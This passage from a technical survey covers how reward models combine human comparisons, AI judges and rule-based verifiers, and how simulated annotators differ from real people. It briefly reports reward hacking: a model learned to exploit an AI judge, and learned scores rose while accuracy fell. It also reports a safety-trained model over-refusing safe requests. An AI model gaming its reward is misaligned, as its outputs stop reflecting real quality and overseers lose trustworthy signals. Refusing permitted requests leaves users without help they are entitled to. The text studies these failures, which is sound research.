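where α is the permitted error rate. At α = 0.10, this allows at most nine errors in 100 accepted judgements. Across three benchmarks the error rate on new pairs was 9.7% to 9.9%, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many judgements as simpler ones under the same limit.

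The guarantee holds on average over new pairs that resemble the calibration pairs, so the error rate may differ between topics or groups of users. Badshah and colleagues excluded ties and treated the human preference as correct. If a person's ratings and comparisons conflict, the designer first has to decide which to treat as correct.

An uncertain reward model can defer to a better model instead of abstaining. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that estimates how far a pair of answers lies from its training data. It sends unfamiliar pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a slower reasoning model. On the benchmark RM-Bench, deferring on 44% of pairs raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, while deferring on the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it to 77.1%.

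Accuracy rose by 24 percentage points in both mathematics and coding, where answers can be checked, but by only 6 in chat. Xu and colleagues designed the uncertainty score to exclude close calls between familiar answers, because they expected a stronger judge to help more with missing knowledge than with disagreement inherent in people's preferences. The score therefore doesn't test for conflict. Using the system to train a language model brought only a small improvement. The win rate on Arena-Hard was 29.8% when 18% of pairs were deferred based on the score, 28.5% with random deferral and 28.1% with none.

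### Dropping contested feedback

Developers often discard disputed examples. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset for reward models, removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) supports such filtering with early experiments in which reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, applied a version of the held-out prediction test to individual comparisons. They trained models on half the data, measured how badly each model predicted the comparisons in the other half, and repeated this with three random splits. They then ran DPO on only the most predictable comparisons, which improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16% over ordinary DPO.

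Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of comparisons didn't help, so the discarded comparisons were not mainly labeling mistakes. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one, so a filter tuned for a small model may discard hard cases that a larger one could learn from.

In the merging example, a filter like this could remove the most important evidence. A learner fitted to the demonstrations assigns the four comparisons a low probability. If it drops them, its confidence in "fast" returns to 99.8%, even if the demonstrations were the biased source.

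Filtering can also remove legitimate minority views. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements reflected individual tastes or unclear prompts, not annotator error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive. In 58% of the cases where two annotators chose different labels, both had highlighted more than half of all the words that either gave as reasons, so they had noticed largely the same things but applied different standards for calling a post hateful.

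In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how five ways of handling disagreement among raters affect training. They collected ratings of language model answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then fine-tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
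| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so the unanimous set was much smaller, which could explain much of its poor result. Lack of data is less likely to explain the gap between averaging and majority vote, since both reduce each answer's ratings to one label. The experiment measured toxicity using scores from GPT-4o-mini, so it shows that disputed ratings contained useful information, but it doesn't show whether the models represented minority views fairly.

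A filter can target unreliable answers more narrowly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes only logical contradictions and models the remaining disagreement as a distribution. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests excluding or down-weighting annotators who contradict themselves and questions whose answers depend on the wording. A consistency check within each format would not flag a driver who consistently merges fast but prefers caution in comparisons just as consistently.

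*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the usual practice of filtering out disagreements. To train reward models for minority groups, it keeps only the comparisons in which the group disagrees with a general reward model, about a third to a half of the data.

### Choosing whom to ask

If several people can answer, the learner also has to choose whom to ask. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives each teacher a β and a cost per question. At every step, the learner either acts on its current belief or asks a teacher to compare two items. It plans several steps ahead, so it asks only when the answer is likely to improve later actions enough to justify the cost.

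A less reliable teacher can be more informative. Suppose one item is better than another by either 1 point or 3. A teacher with a β of 50 almost always picks the better item either way, so the answers don't reveal the size of the gap. A teacher with a β of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time if the gap is 1 and 82% if it is 3, so the learner can estimate the gap from repeated answers.

In simulations, a program recommended conferences to a student and could consult three professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The program got higher rewards when it chose which professor to consult than when it consulted one at random. Choosing also beat a schedule that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. But the fixed schedule always used the professor with a β of 0.01, who was barely better than chance, so that comparison exaggerates the benefit of choosing when to ask.

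*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses the question and the teacher together, and lets a teacher's reliability vary by topic, which suits a group whose members have different expertise. Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers want the same thing. If the teachers want different things, choosing one of them settles the conflict in that teacher's favour.

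Choosing questions by model disagreement can also fail when real people answer them. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), asking about the pairs on which models disagreed often helped when a simulated oracle answered. When crowdworkers answered, no method did better with these questions than with random ones. The paper suggests that the crowd held several distinct preferences that the reward models couldn't represent.

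## Human comparisons, AI feedback and rule-based rewards in language models

Developers can train language models on feedback from people, AI judges and verifiers. A verifier is a program that checks an answer against a known solution, a set of software tests or a required format.

Verifiers and learned reward models make different mistakes. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested both on 750 answers to 250 mathematics problems chosen because their answers are hard to check automatically.

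| Method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest program | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best program | 68.4% | 0% |
| Language model trained to check answers | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The programs almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject many correct ones, for example when the items in a list are in a different order. The reward model recognises more of the unusual correct answers but also accepts many wrong ones. A developer who uses both has to decide what happens when they disagree.

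### Dividing the labels by subject

One solution is to give each source its own subject. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. Their procedure at Anthropic was:

1. A helpful model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then writes a critique of each answer based on a written principle, and revises the answer. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revisions.
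2. The resulting model produces two answers to each harmful prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better follows a principle. There were only about ten principles, which together form the "constitution".
3. A single reward model trains on these AI comparisons together with people's comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning then optimises its score.

Crowdworkers judged the final models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Part of this gain may come from a change in instructions. The crowdworkers who labelled the earlier data had rewarded evasive answers, while those who evaluated the new models had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

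Dividing the labels means people and the AI judge rarely assess the same pair, so their labels seldom directly conflict. In the merging example, this would mean letting the comparisons decide how the car merges and the demonstrations decide everything else. Conflict can return when a request involves both helpfulness and harm. A question about dangerous doses of a medicine may come from a nurse, and the reward model then has to weigh what it learned about helpful answers against what it learned about harmful ones.

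Developers have since added verifiers to this division. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *RLBFF* that developers train recent general-purpose open-weight models on both human preferences and verifiable rewards. The verifiers typically cover mathematics with a single correct answer, competitive programming and precise instructions, such as using a word a certain number of times. Human preferences cover the much wider range of requests that no program can check. Olmo 3's developers also use the two sources in separate stages, with comparisons before verifiable rewards.

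For tasks such as proofs, where many different answers can be right, developers can give an AI judge the scoring criteria and, if available, the correct answer. The judge can still be unreliable. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports an experiment in which a small model trained on school mathematics with a judge that could see the correct answers. The model still learned to exploit the judge, and its true reward collapsed.

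### Sending each example to a person or an AI

An AI judge may be reliable on most questions in a subject and poor on a few, so assigning annotators by subject is too coarse. In 2024, Miranda and colleagues proposed instead sending each example to whichever kind of annotator suits it.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs of programming answers and 1,000 pairs of medical answers. People mislabel 15% of each, while the AI judge mislabels 5% of the programming pairs and 30% of the medical ones. Using only people gives 300 wrong labels, and using only the judge gives 350. Sending the medical pairs to people and the programming pairs to the judge gives 200. A real router would use finer features than the subject, but it would still need estimates of both error rates for each kind of example, so people and the judge have to label some of the same examples.

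The count of wrong labels can be misleading, because the judge's 50 programming errors might all favour longer answers, and the reward model could learn that bias. Routing also hides disagreement, because each example gets only one label.

Human labels cost so much more than AI labels that they are hard to justify unless they are much better. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared the two for training classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. People labelled 530 examples, chosen by an active-learning method, for $44. A GPT model labelled about 25,000 for $29, so each human label cost about 70 times as much as an AI label. Training on the AI labels gave better results with three of the four classifiers and similar results with the fourth. Hate speech detection is a classification task, so the result may not carry over to reward models.

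*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human labels to guide its AI annotators, rather than to replace their labels on selected examples. For each new pair of answers, the program retrieves similar pairs that people have already labelled and includes them in the prompt. Several language models judge the new pair repeatedly, with the two answers in random order, and the program combines their votes. After each round, the developers check the result against a separate set of human labels. Because the same labelled pair can appear in many prompts, a single human judgement can influence many AI labels, and so can any mistake in it.

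### Adding a score for rules

Rules and learned preferences can also score the same answer. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe a method that OpenAI developed for requests that may be unsafe. It adds the two scores:

total reward = R(answer) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(answer).

R is a reward model trained on people's comparisons of helpfulness. Each φᵢ is a feature of the answer, usually a grading model's estimate of the probability that the answer fits a simple description, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". The method used 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the written policy called for answering the request, refusing it briefly or refusing it with empathy.

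To choose the weights wᵢ, Mu and colleagues generated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts and ranked them by the policy. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. They then minimised the average of

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer).

This penalises every pair in which the better answer scores less than one point above the worse one. The reward model R stays fixed, so if it scores forbidden content highly, the rule weights must grow large enough to outweigh that score. The written policy therefore determines which answer should rank higher, and the fitting procedure finds weights that produce that ranking.

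People contributed only 518 labelled answers to the rule score, which the researchers used to improve the grading prompts. For comparison, they also trained a model on human safety labels. Human evaluators then assessed the models' answers:

| Training data | No forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
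| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused about one safe request in seven, partly because of how the data was collected. In an early run, the model refused every safe request in the evaluation because too few comparisons ranked unnecessary refusals low. Mu and colleagues corrected the data before the runs in the table, but the imbalance is a reason not to treat the result as proof that rules are better than people. The imbalance does show that a developer can correct a written rule more easily than a large set of labels.

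The method also depends on a capable grading model. The largest grader classified the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%.

### When a sum prefers the wrong answer

Suppose a language model gives two answers to a mathematics question. One is correct but curt, and scores 1 on the checker and 0.2 on preference. The other is wrong but pleasing, and scores 0 and 0.9. If preference has weight w, the totals are

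correct answer: 1 + 0.2w
wrong answer: 0.9w.

They are equal when w is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Above that weight, the sum prefers the wrong answer.

Mu and colleagues' fitting rule would avoid this if the policy ranked the correct answer first. With the preference weight fixed at 1, the correct answer leads by one point once the checker's weight reaches 1.7. This is the same ratio as a preference weight of 0.59 and a checker weight of 1.

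A weight that works for one pair of rewards may fail for another. If preference scores always lie between 0 and 1, any preference weight w below 1 keeps correct answers ahead of wrong ones, because even a perfect preference score cannot make up for failing the checker. But many reward models, including the Bradley-Terry ones in HelpSteer2-Preference, have no fixed range, so even with a weight of 1, the learned score could easily outweigh the checker's.

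### Normalising before or after the sum

The weights that a developer writes down are often not the weights that training uses. Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and converts each reward to an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If the developer adds the rewards first and then normalises the total, the answers keep their ranking by total reward. Each reward's contribution depends on its weight multiplied by its spread within the group. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, warns that a high-variance reward can therefore dominate the others even if the developer meant them all to count.

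*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. In the example with two answers, the checker's scores of 1 and 0 become 0.71 and −0.71, and the preference scores of 0.2 and 0.9 become −0.71 and 0.71. The answers now tie at equal weights, and the wrong answer wins if the preference weight is above 1, compared with 1.43 in the plain sum. The size of the preference gap no longer matters. Preference scores of 0.50 and 0.51 would produce the same tie, whereas in the plain sum the wrong answer would win only with a preference weight above 100.

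In larger groups, the balance changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose four of eight answers are correct. The checker's scores then have a standard deviation of 0.53, and passing the check is worth 1.9 units after normalisation. If the group's preference scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, a preference score 0.1 higher is worth 2 units, enough to put a wrong answer ahead of a correct one. If their standard deviation is 0.3, the same difference is worth only 0.33 units.

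Liu and colleagues normalise each reward separately because normalising the total can erase useful differences. Suppose a model gives two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one point, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. Normalising the total gives the same advantages if the second answer earns both points, whereas separate normalisation doubles them to −1.41 and 1.41. A further normalisation across the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards.

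In experiments at Nvidia, normalising each reward separately usually gave better results than applying GRPO to the summed rewards. With separate normalisation, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and followed the required format 80.7% of the time instead of 76.3%. All the rewards came from automatic checks, so the experiments did not test a learned preference score.

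### Gates instead of weights

Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weights may have little effect if one reward is much easier to earn than another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly and keep its answers below 4,000 tokens. The model quickly learned to write short answers, but they were correct less often. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by no more than 1.3 percentage points.

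A gate that gave the model the reward for a short answer only if the answer was also correct worked better. With separate normalisation, the gate raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before this training, the model had solved 55.4% of the problems and exceeded the length limit 85.6% of the time. The gate also made the effects of changing the weight on length more predictable.

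In the example with the curt and the pleasing answer, a gate would count preference only for answers that pass the checker. The correct answer would score 1 + 0.2w and the wrong one 0, so the correct answer would score higher at any positive weight. But because all rejected answers score the same, the model learns nothing from a hard problem if every answer to it fails the check.

### Ranking by correctness, then preference

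Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, keep the priority of the checker but also rank the answers that fail. Their learned score comes from a process reward model, which assesses the steps of an answer's reasoning. The method has three steps:

1. Sort the answers in a group by whether they pass the checker.
2. Within the correct answers, and within the wrong ones, sort by the learned score. Answers that tie on both share their average rank.
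3. Convert the ranks into evenly spaced advantages from 2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst.

In a group of G answers, the answer ranked k gets an advantage of 2 − 4(k − 1)/(G − 1). In the running example, the curt answer gets 2 and the pleasing one gets −2, no matter how large the difference in preference is.

Pronesti and colleagues compared this method with other ways of using the same two scores. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. In the table, each sum's percentage is the checker's share of the total weight.

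| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checker only | 37.4% |
| Learned score only | 36.4% |
| Sum, 20% checker | 36.0% |
| Sum, 50% checker | 37.5% |
| Sum, 80% checker | 39.5% |
| Separate normalisation (GDPO) | 37.6% |
| Priority order (G3PO) | 42.1% |

They attribute the gain to the checker's strict priority. But if the learned score lies between 0 and 1, the weighted sum with 80% of the weight on the checker also puts every correct answer ahead of every wrong one, so ranking answers by that sum would give the same order as G3PO. The remaining 2.6-point difference must then come from something else, most likely the conversion of scores into evenly spaced ranks. The mathematics results also come from a single training run per method.

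Even spacing gives the learned score considerable influence. If four of eight answers are correct, their advantages are 2, 1.43, 0.86 and 0.29, and the best wrong answer gets −0.29. The gap between the best and worst correct answers is three times the gap between the worst correct answer and the best wrong one. If seven of the eight are correct, the three correct answers with the lowest learned scores get negative advantages, so training makes them less likely. Training under a priority order can therefore discourage a correct but curt answer when most of the other answers are also correct.

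G3PO also did better than the checker alone on medical questions, averaging 65.2% accuracy against 62.7%. At finding flaws in clinical trials, it averaged 59.5% against 57.7%, but a specialised method that could check individual steps reached 60.8%.

The priority order limits the harm from reward hacking but does not prevent it. When Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times as long, the average learned score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 with the summed rewards and from 0.64 to 0.77 with G3PO. Answers became much longer under both methods. Accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points with the sum and by 0.5 with G3PO, which never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one because of a better learned score.

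### When the checker is wrong

Suppose the reference solution is "3 hours" and the curt answer says "180 minutes". A strict program rejects the curt answer, which then has a program score of 0 and a preference score of 0.2. The pleasing wrong answer still has 0 and 0.9. Both the priority order and a sum with any positive preference weight now rank the wrong answer first.

A weighted sum can still rank answers correctly when the learned score is right and the checker is wrong. Suppose a well-explained correct answer gets 0 from the checker and a learned score of 0.9, while a wrong answer gets 1 and 0.2. The sum ranks the correct answer first if the preference weight is above 1.43, but the priority order never does. Choosing between the two methods means choosing which source to trust, as with tempering and cutting. In the tests by Tao and colleagues, checking programs rarely accepted wrong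 answers, which supports putting the checker first in mathematics. A loose test suite for software could accept wrong answers more often.

Tao and colleagues deal with correct answers that the checker misses by giving the learned score a limited range on each side of its verdict. Let s run from 0 for the lowest learned score among the answers with the same verdict to 1 for the highest. The reward is then

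rejected answer: −a + 2a · s
accepted answer: 1 − b + 2b · s,

where the designer chooses a and b. With both at 0.1, rejected answers score between −0.1 and 0.1, and accepted answers between 0.9 and 1.1. The ranges stay apart only if a + b is less than 1, so wide ranges would bring back the problem with sums. The method then multiplies the reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger for prompts where the learned scores vary more.

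If the checker rejects every answer to a prompt, this method can still reward a correct answer that the reward model scores highly. On mathematics tasks with answers that are hard to verify, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.3 when trained this way, 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. However, if a wrong answer has the highest learned score in the rejected group, training will favour that answer.

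### Turning comments into yes-or-no questions

Another approach is to make human feedback more like a checker's verdict by asking about one quality at a time. If one person prefers an answer because it is clear and another dislikes it because it is inaccurate, their overall comparisons conflict. Their judgments could both be correct if they answered separate questions about clarity and accuracy.

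Wang and colleagues at Nvidia built such data from HelpSteer3-Feedback, a dataset with up to three written comments on each of about 80,000 answers. They proceeded as follows:

1. A language model reads each comment and extracts principles, such as "clarity" or "includes inline comments", with a verdict of yes, no or partially. It has to quote the passage that supports each one.
2. A program removes principles whose quotation does not match the comment.
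3. The researchers drop the "partially" verdicts, about 14% of the total, because people mean different things by them.
4. They keep a principle only if every other annotator's comment contains one with a similar meaning.

This reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000, and merging those with the same meaning left 33,000. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and a majority agreed with the extracted principle in 88.9% of cases.

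The reward model receives a prompt, an answer and a principle, and learns to predict "yes" or "no". Its reward is log P(yes) − log P(no). A model still checks the answer, but the developer can see and change the principle it applies.

On RM-Bench, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, this model scored 83.6, compared with 78.5 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons of similar answers. On JudgeBench, which concentrates on difficult questions of correctness, the scores were 76.3 and 68.9. But this model was given a principle suited to each category of question. When it was given "accuracy of information" every time, its scores fell to 81.9 and 70.9, so much of its advantage on JudgeBench came from having a suitable principle for each category. The Bradley-Terry model did better on the easiest part of RM-Bench, scoring 89.2 to this model's 85.5.

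Wang and colleagues also used the principles to train a 32-billion-parameter language model, with a slower reward model that reasons before judging a response. The language model's score on Arena Hard v2, a test on difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley-Terry reward model. The two reward models differ in kind as well as in feedback format, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the principles.

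The method separates disagreements about different qualities, but it does little when people disagree about the same quality. The fourth step also discards any principle that only one annotator noticed, even if that annotator was an expert who spotted a real error.

### Correcting AI labels with a small human set

AI judges can label far more data than people can, but their errors are often systematic. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that judges favour answers from models similar to themselves, in addition to the position and length biases described earlier. Adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels hardly changes such a bias.

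Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. In another 500 similar pairs, the judge picks the longer answer 72% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time. Pooling all the labels gives 69%. Subtracting the judge's measured bias of 17 percentage points from 70% gives an estimate of 53%, close to the human figure.

Xia and colleagues apply the same idea to the training loss of DPO. The AI judge also labels the pairs that people have labelled, and the corrected loss is

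L(AI-labelled pairs, AI labels) − [L(human-labelled pairs, AI labels) − L(human-labelled pairs, human labels)].

The part in brackets estimates how much the judge's bias distorts the loss. If the human-labelled and AI-labelled answers come from different models, the method gives more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble the AI-labelled ones. This works only if the human-labelled set covers the same kinds of answers as the AI-labelled set.

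A small set of human comparisons also limits the precision of the correction. In the example with 500 pairs, if people and the AI judge disagree on a quarter of them, the estimated bias has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Labelling more pairs with the AI judge alone would not reduce this standard error.

Xia and colleagues tested the method with judges that they had deliberately biased towards the first answer, longer answers or answers similar to the judge's own. These judges agreed with the trusted labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat a reference when 20% of the labels were trusted:

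| Task | All labels mixed | With correction | Only trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to training on trusted labels alone. For summaries, it still helped when only 5% of the labels were trusted, raising the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5%. A GPT model not used in the training also rated the corrected models higher for summaries and dialogue, but by smaller margins.

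In these experiments, models supplied the trusted labels in place of people. A reward model did so for the film reviews, and a version of Claude Haiku did so for the other two tasks, where it also judged the results in the table. The experiments therefore show that the method can move one model's labels closer to another's. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators. It reports results competitive with training on human labels alone, using far fewer human labels. The gains over uncorrected AI labels were largest when those labels differed most from people's preferences.

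Both methods treat the trusted labels as correct. If people prefer a pleasing wrong answer to a curt correct one, using their labels to adjust an accurate AI judge will move it towards the same mistake.

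## Simulated feedback and real participants as tests

Most experiments on combining feedback types replace people with simulated oracles, programs that generate feedback from a reward function the researchers already know. Researchers can't look up a real person's reward function, but with an oracle they can train an agent on the learned reward and measure how much true reward it earns (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021, *B-Pref*). Oracles also answer immediately. In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, labelling one full training run would take a person about nine hours, and the researchers ran each setting three times in each of nine games.

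### Six feedback types from one reward

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz and colleagues first train expert agents on the known reward. They then take clips of up to 50 steps from 20 saved versions of four such agents, so the behaviour varies in quality. A program turns the clips into feedback:

| Feedback type | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Rating | divides the range of returns into ten equal bands and scores each clip from 1 to 10 |
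| Comparison | picks the clip with the higher return, leaving out near ties |
| Correction | lets an expert act from the clip's first state, and keeps the result if it earns more |
| Demonstration | reuses the experts' best clips on their own |
| Description | groups similar states and actions, and reports the group's average reward |
| Comparison of descriptions | picks the group with the higher average reward |

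A single number sets the noise level for every feedback type. Metz and colleagues call it β, but we write s because a larger value here means less reliable feedback. Ratings get a random error with a standard deviation of 10 × s, within the limits of the scale. For comparisons, the program adds noise to the rewards before picking a winner, so most mistakes occur between options with similar rewards. For descriptions, the error is proportional to the range of the groups' rewards. For demonstrations, the program shifts the states and actions by s times their usual spread.

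At s = 0.1, a rating is typically off by about a point and a demonstration is slightly jittery. A real person who makes one of these errors may not make the other. In two locomotion tasks, as s grew, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than rewards learned from descriptions. That ranking depends on how the scheme equates errors across feedback types. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their noise model is simple and encourage studies with people to find appropriate values for each type.

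### The flawed teachers of B-Pref

B-Pref covers only comparisons but simulates more kinds of mistake. For each pair of clips, the program:

1. Skips the question if both clips earn less than a set threshold.
2. Declares a tie if their totals differ by less than a second threshold.
3. Otherwise chooses by the Bradley-Terry model, after multiplying the reward k steps before the end of the clip by γᵏ.
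4. Reverses the choice with probability ε.

Lee and colleagues built six simulated teachers from these steps. "Oracle" makes no errors, and each of the others differs from it in one way. "Stoc" has a β of 1, "Mistake" reverses 10% of its answers, "Skip" and "Equal" each use one of the two thresholds, and "Myopic" has a γ of 0.9. In a 50-step clip, the myopic teacher gives the first step 0.6% as much weight as the last.

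Two learning algorithms did fairly well on walking and robot-arm tasks when the labels were correct, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Mistake is especially problematic for a Bradley-Terry learner because it reverses labels on obvious comparisons as often as on close ones. With β at 1 and a gap of 10 points between the two options, the model assigns the wrong choice a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

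Myopic is the only one of B-Pref's six simulated teachers that consistently distorts the value of the clips it compares. If a myopic teacher compared clips and a far-sighted one gave demonstrations, the two sources could conflict systematically even though both were based on the same reward. B-Pref doesn't test this because it has only one feedback type.

### Why these oracles rarely produce a conflict

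If an oracle draws every feedback type from one reward using the learner's own choice model, the sources can disagree only by chance. In the merging example, if "cautious" is true and β is 1, six demonstrations will all be fast about 4 times in 10,000. Among 10,000 simulated drivers, half wanting each kind of merge, we would expect only four or five to give six fast demonstrations and four cautious comparisons. With β at 5, the figure falls to about one driver in a billion.

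The simulation also favours multiplying the likelihoods over other ways of handling the conflict. Among the few drivers who produce this pattern, 88% want fast merges, which is exactly the probability the learner gets by multiplying. No other rule can give more accurate probabilities on average, because the learner's assumptions are true in the simulation. A learner that widens its belief or asks the driver will therefore look needlessly cautious.

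Physicists call this problem the "inverse crime", which Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, defines as using the same, or nearly the same, theory to produce synthetic data and to work backwards from them. Reward learning also works backwards, from behaviour to the reward behind it. Larian and colleagues define demonstrations, comparisons and corrections through one reward and one framework of choice. As β goes to infinity, a demonstration becomes a set of comparisons that the demonstrated trajectory wins or ties, so an error-free comparison drawn from the same reward cannot contradict it.

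Making the oracle noisier than the learner assumes, as MAVRL's simulations do, tests whether the learner is robust to noise, but not whether it can handle people whose demonstrations contradict what they say. The oracle of Metz and colleagues is a partial exception, because its demonstrations come from trained agents whose habits the known reward may not explain. Rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated less with the true reward than those learned from other feedback types, which Metz and colleagues attribute to dependence on these expert agents.

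Researchers can also build a conflict into the simulation. *ABC-Align* (2026) uses a true reward with a vector w of 20 weights and adds a second source that judges by w + μv, where v is a random unit vector. At a μ of about 4.5, the two rewards typically disagree on roughly a quarter of pairs, and more data doesn't reduce that share. Both sources give comparisons, but a designer could use the same construction to generate demonstrations from one reward and comparisons from the other. The simulations in *Human irrationality* avoid the circularity differently, by generating behaviour from a biased planner while the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality.

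These designs still require someone to decide what the bias looks like. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that realistic models must vary between people and contexts and change over time. The difficulty remains when a language model plays the person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real users. The simulators inflated AI agents' success rates and gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users expressed dissatisfaction where it was warranted.

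### Human and simulated comparisons side by side

Ibarz and colleagues repeated part of their Atari experiment with contractors in place of the oracle. Human comparisons led to a higher score in Beamrider, similar scores in most games, and clearly lower ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The lower scores were partly due to contractors favouring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring. They meant to encourage promising behaviour, but the resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive movements.

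In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors also penalised the character's death, which the game score does not. Ibarz and colleagues therefore distinguish mislabelling from a mismatch between the annotator's reward and the game's. Only mislabelling is clearly an error, but both lower the score, so an experiment that measures success by the score counts different preferences as annotation errors.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, made the same kind of comparison on a larger scale. They hired about 100 crowdworkers with no background in reinforcement learning or robotics, and trained agents on existing recordings with rewards learned from the workers' comparisons or from an oracle's. The table gives game scores and the share of successful drives, averaged over three runs:

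| Task | Oracle's comparisons | Crowd's comparisons | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3.0 | 33.5 | 79.9 |
| Q*bert | 8,171 | 11,302 | 11,013 |
| Pong | 18.5 | 18.6 | 14.5 |
| Driving: cruising | 55% | 62% | 71% |
| Driving: left turn | 52% | 70% | 53% |
| Driving: cutting in | 81% | 80% | 85% |

Here human comparisons worked better than simulated ones in Breakout, the reverse of the earlier result. In simulated robot tasks, the two kinds of label performed similarly, though the oracle's were usually slightly better under the most consistent learning algorithm. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a simple reward leaves out. But the two Breakout experiments also differed in training methods and instructions, so they don't show whether human labels are better or worse than simulated ones.

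The crowd's labels were also unusually clean. The workers studied five expert-annotated examples, and the researchers discarded labels from anyone who fell below an accuracy threshold on questions that experts had answered. In a trial on the left-turn task, this raised agreement with the experts to 98%. The filter removes careless answers, but also those of people who want something different from the experts. Uni-RLHF's platform supports five feedback types, including ratings but not full demonstrations, and its large-scale experiments used only comparisons.

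*Preference Transformer* (2023) also reports that oracle labels often differ from human ones, in one case because the oracle didn't account for whether a simulated ant was heading the right way through a maze. Some older methods did better with oracle labels than with human ones on easy tasks. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), by contrast, one method did much worse with oracle labels. A method's results with simulated labels therefore don't reliably predict its results with human ones.

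Human labels can also be partly simulated. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) showed five volunteers each clip's true return as a tiebreaker for unclear pairs. Most still preferred the lower-return clip when the higher-return one looked clumsy.

### What people judge when they compare clips

Most oracles add up the rewards in each clip. Knox and colleagues tested whether people do the same, using a game in which a delivery van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and usually pays a dollar or two per step. Participants learned these values, drove the van themselves and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

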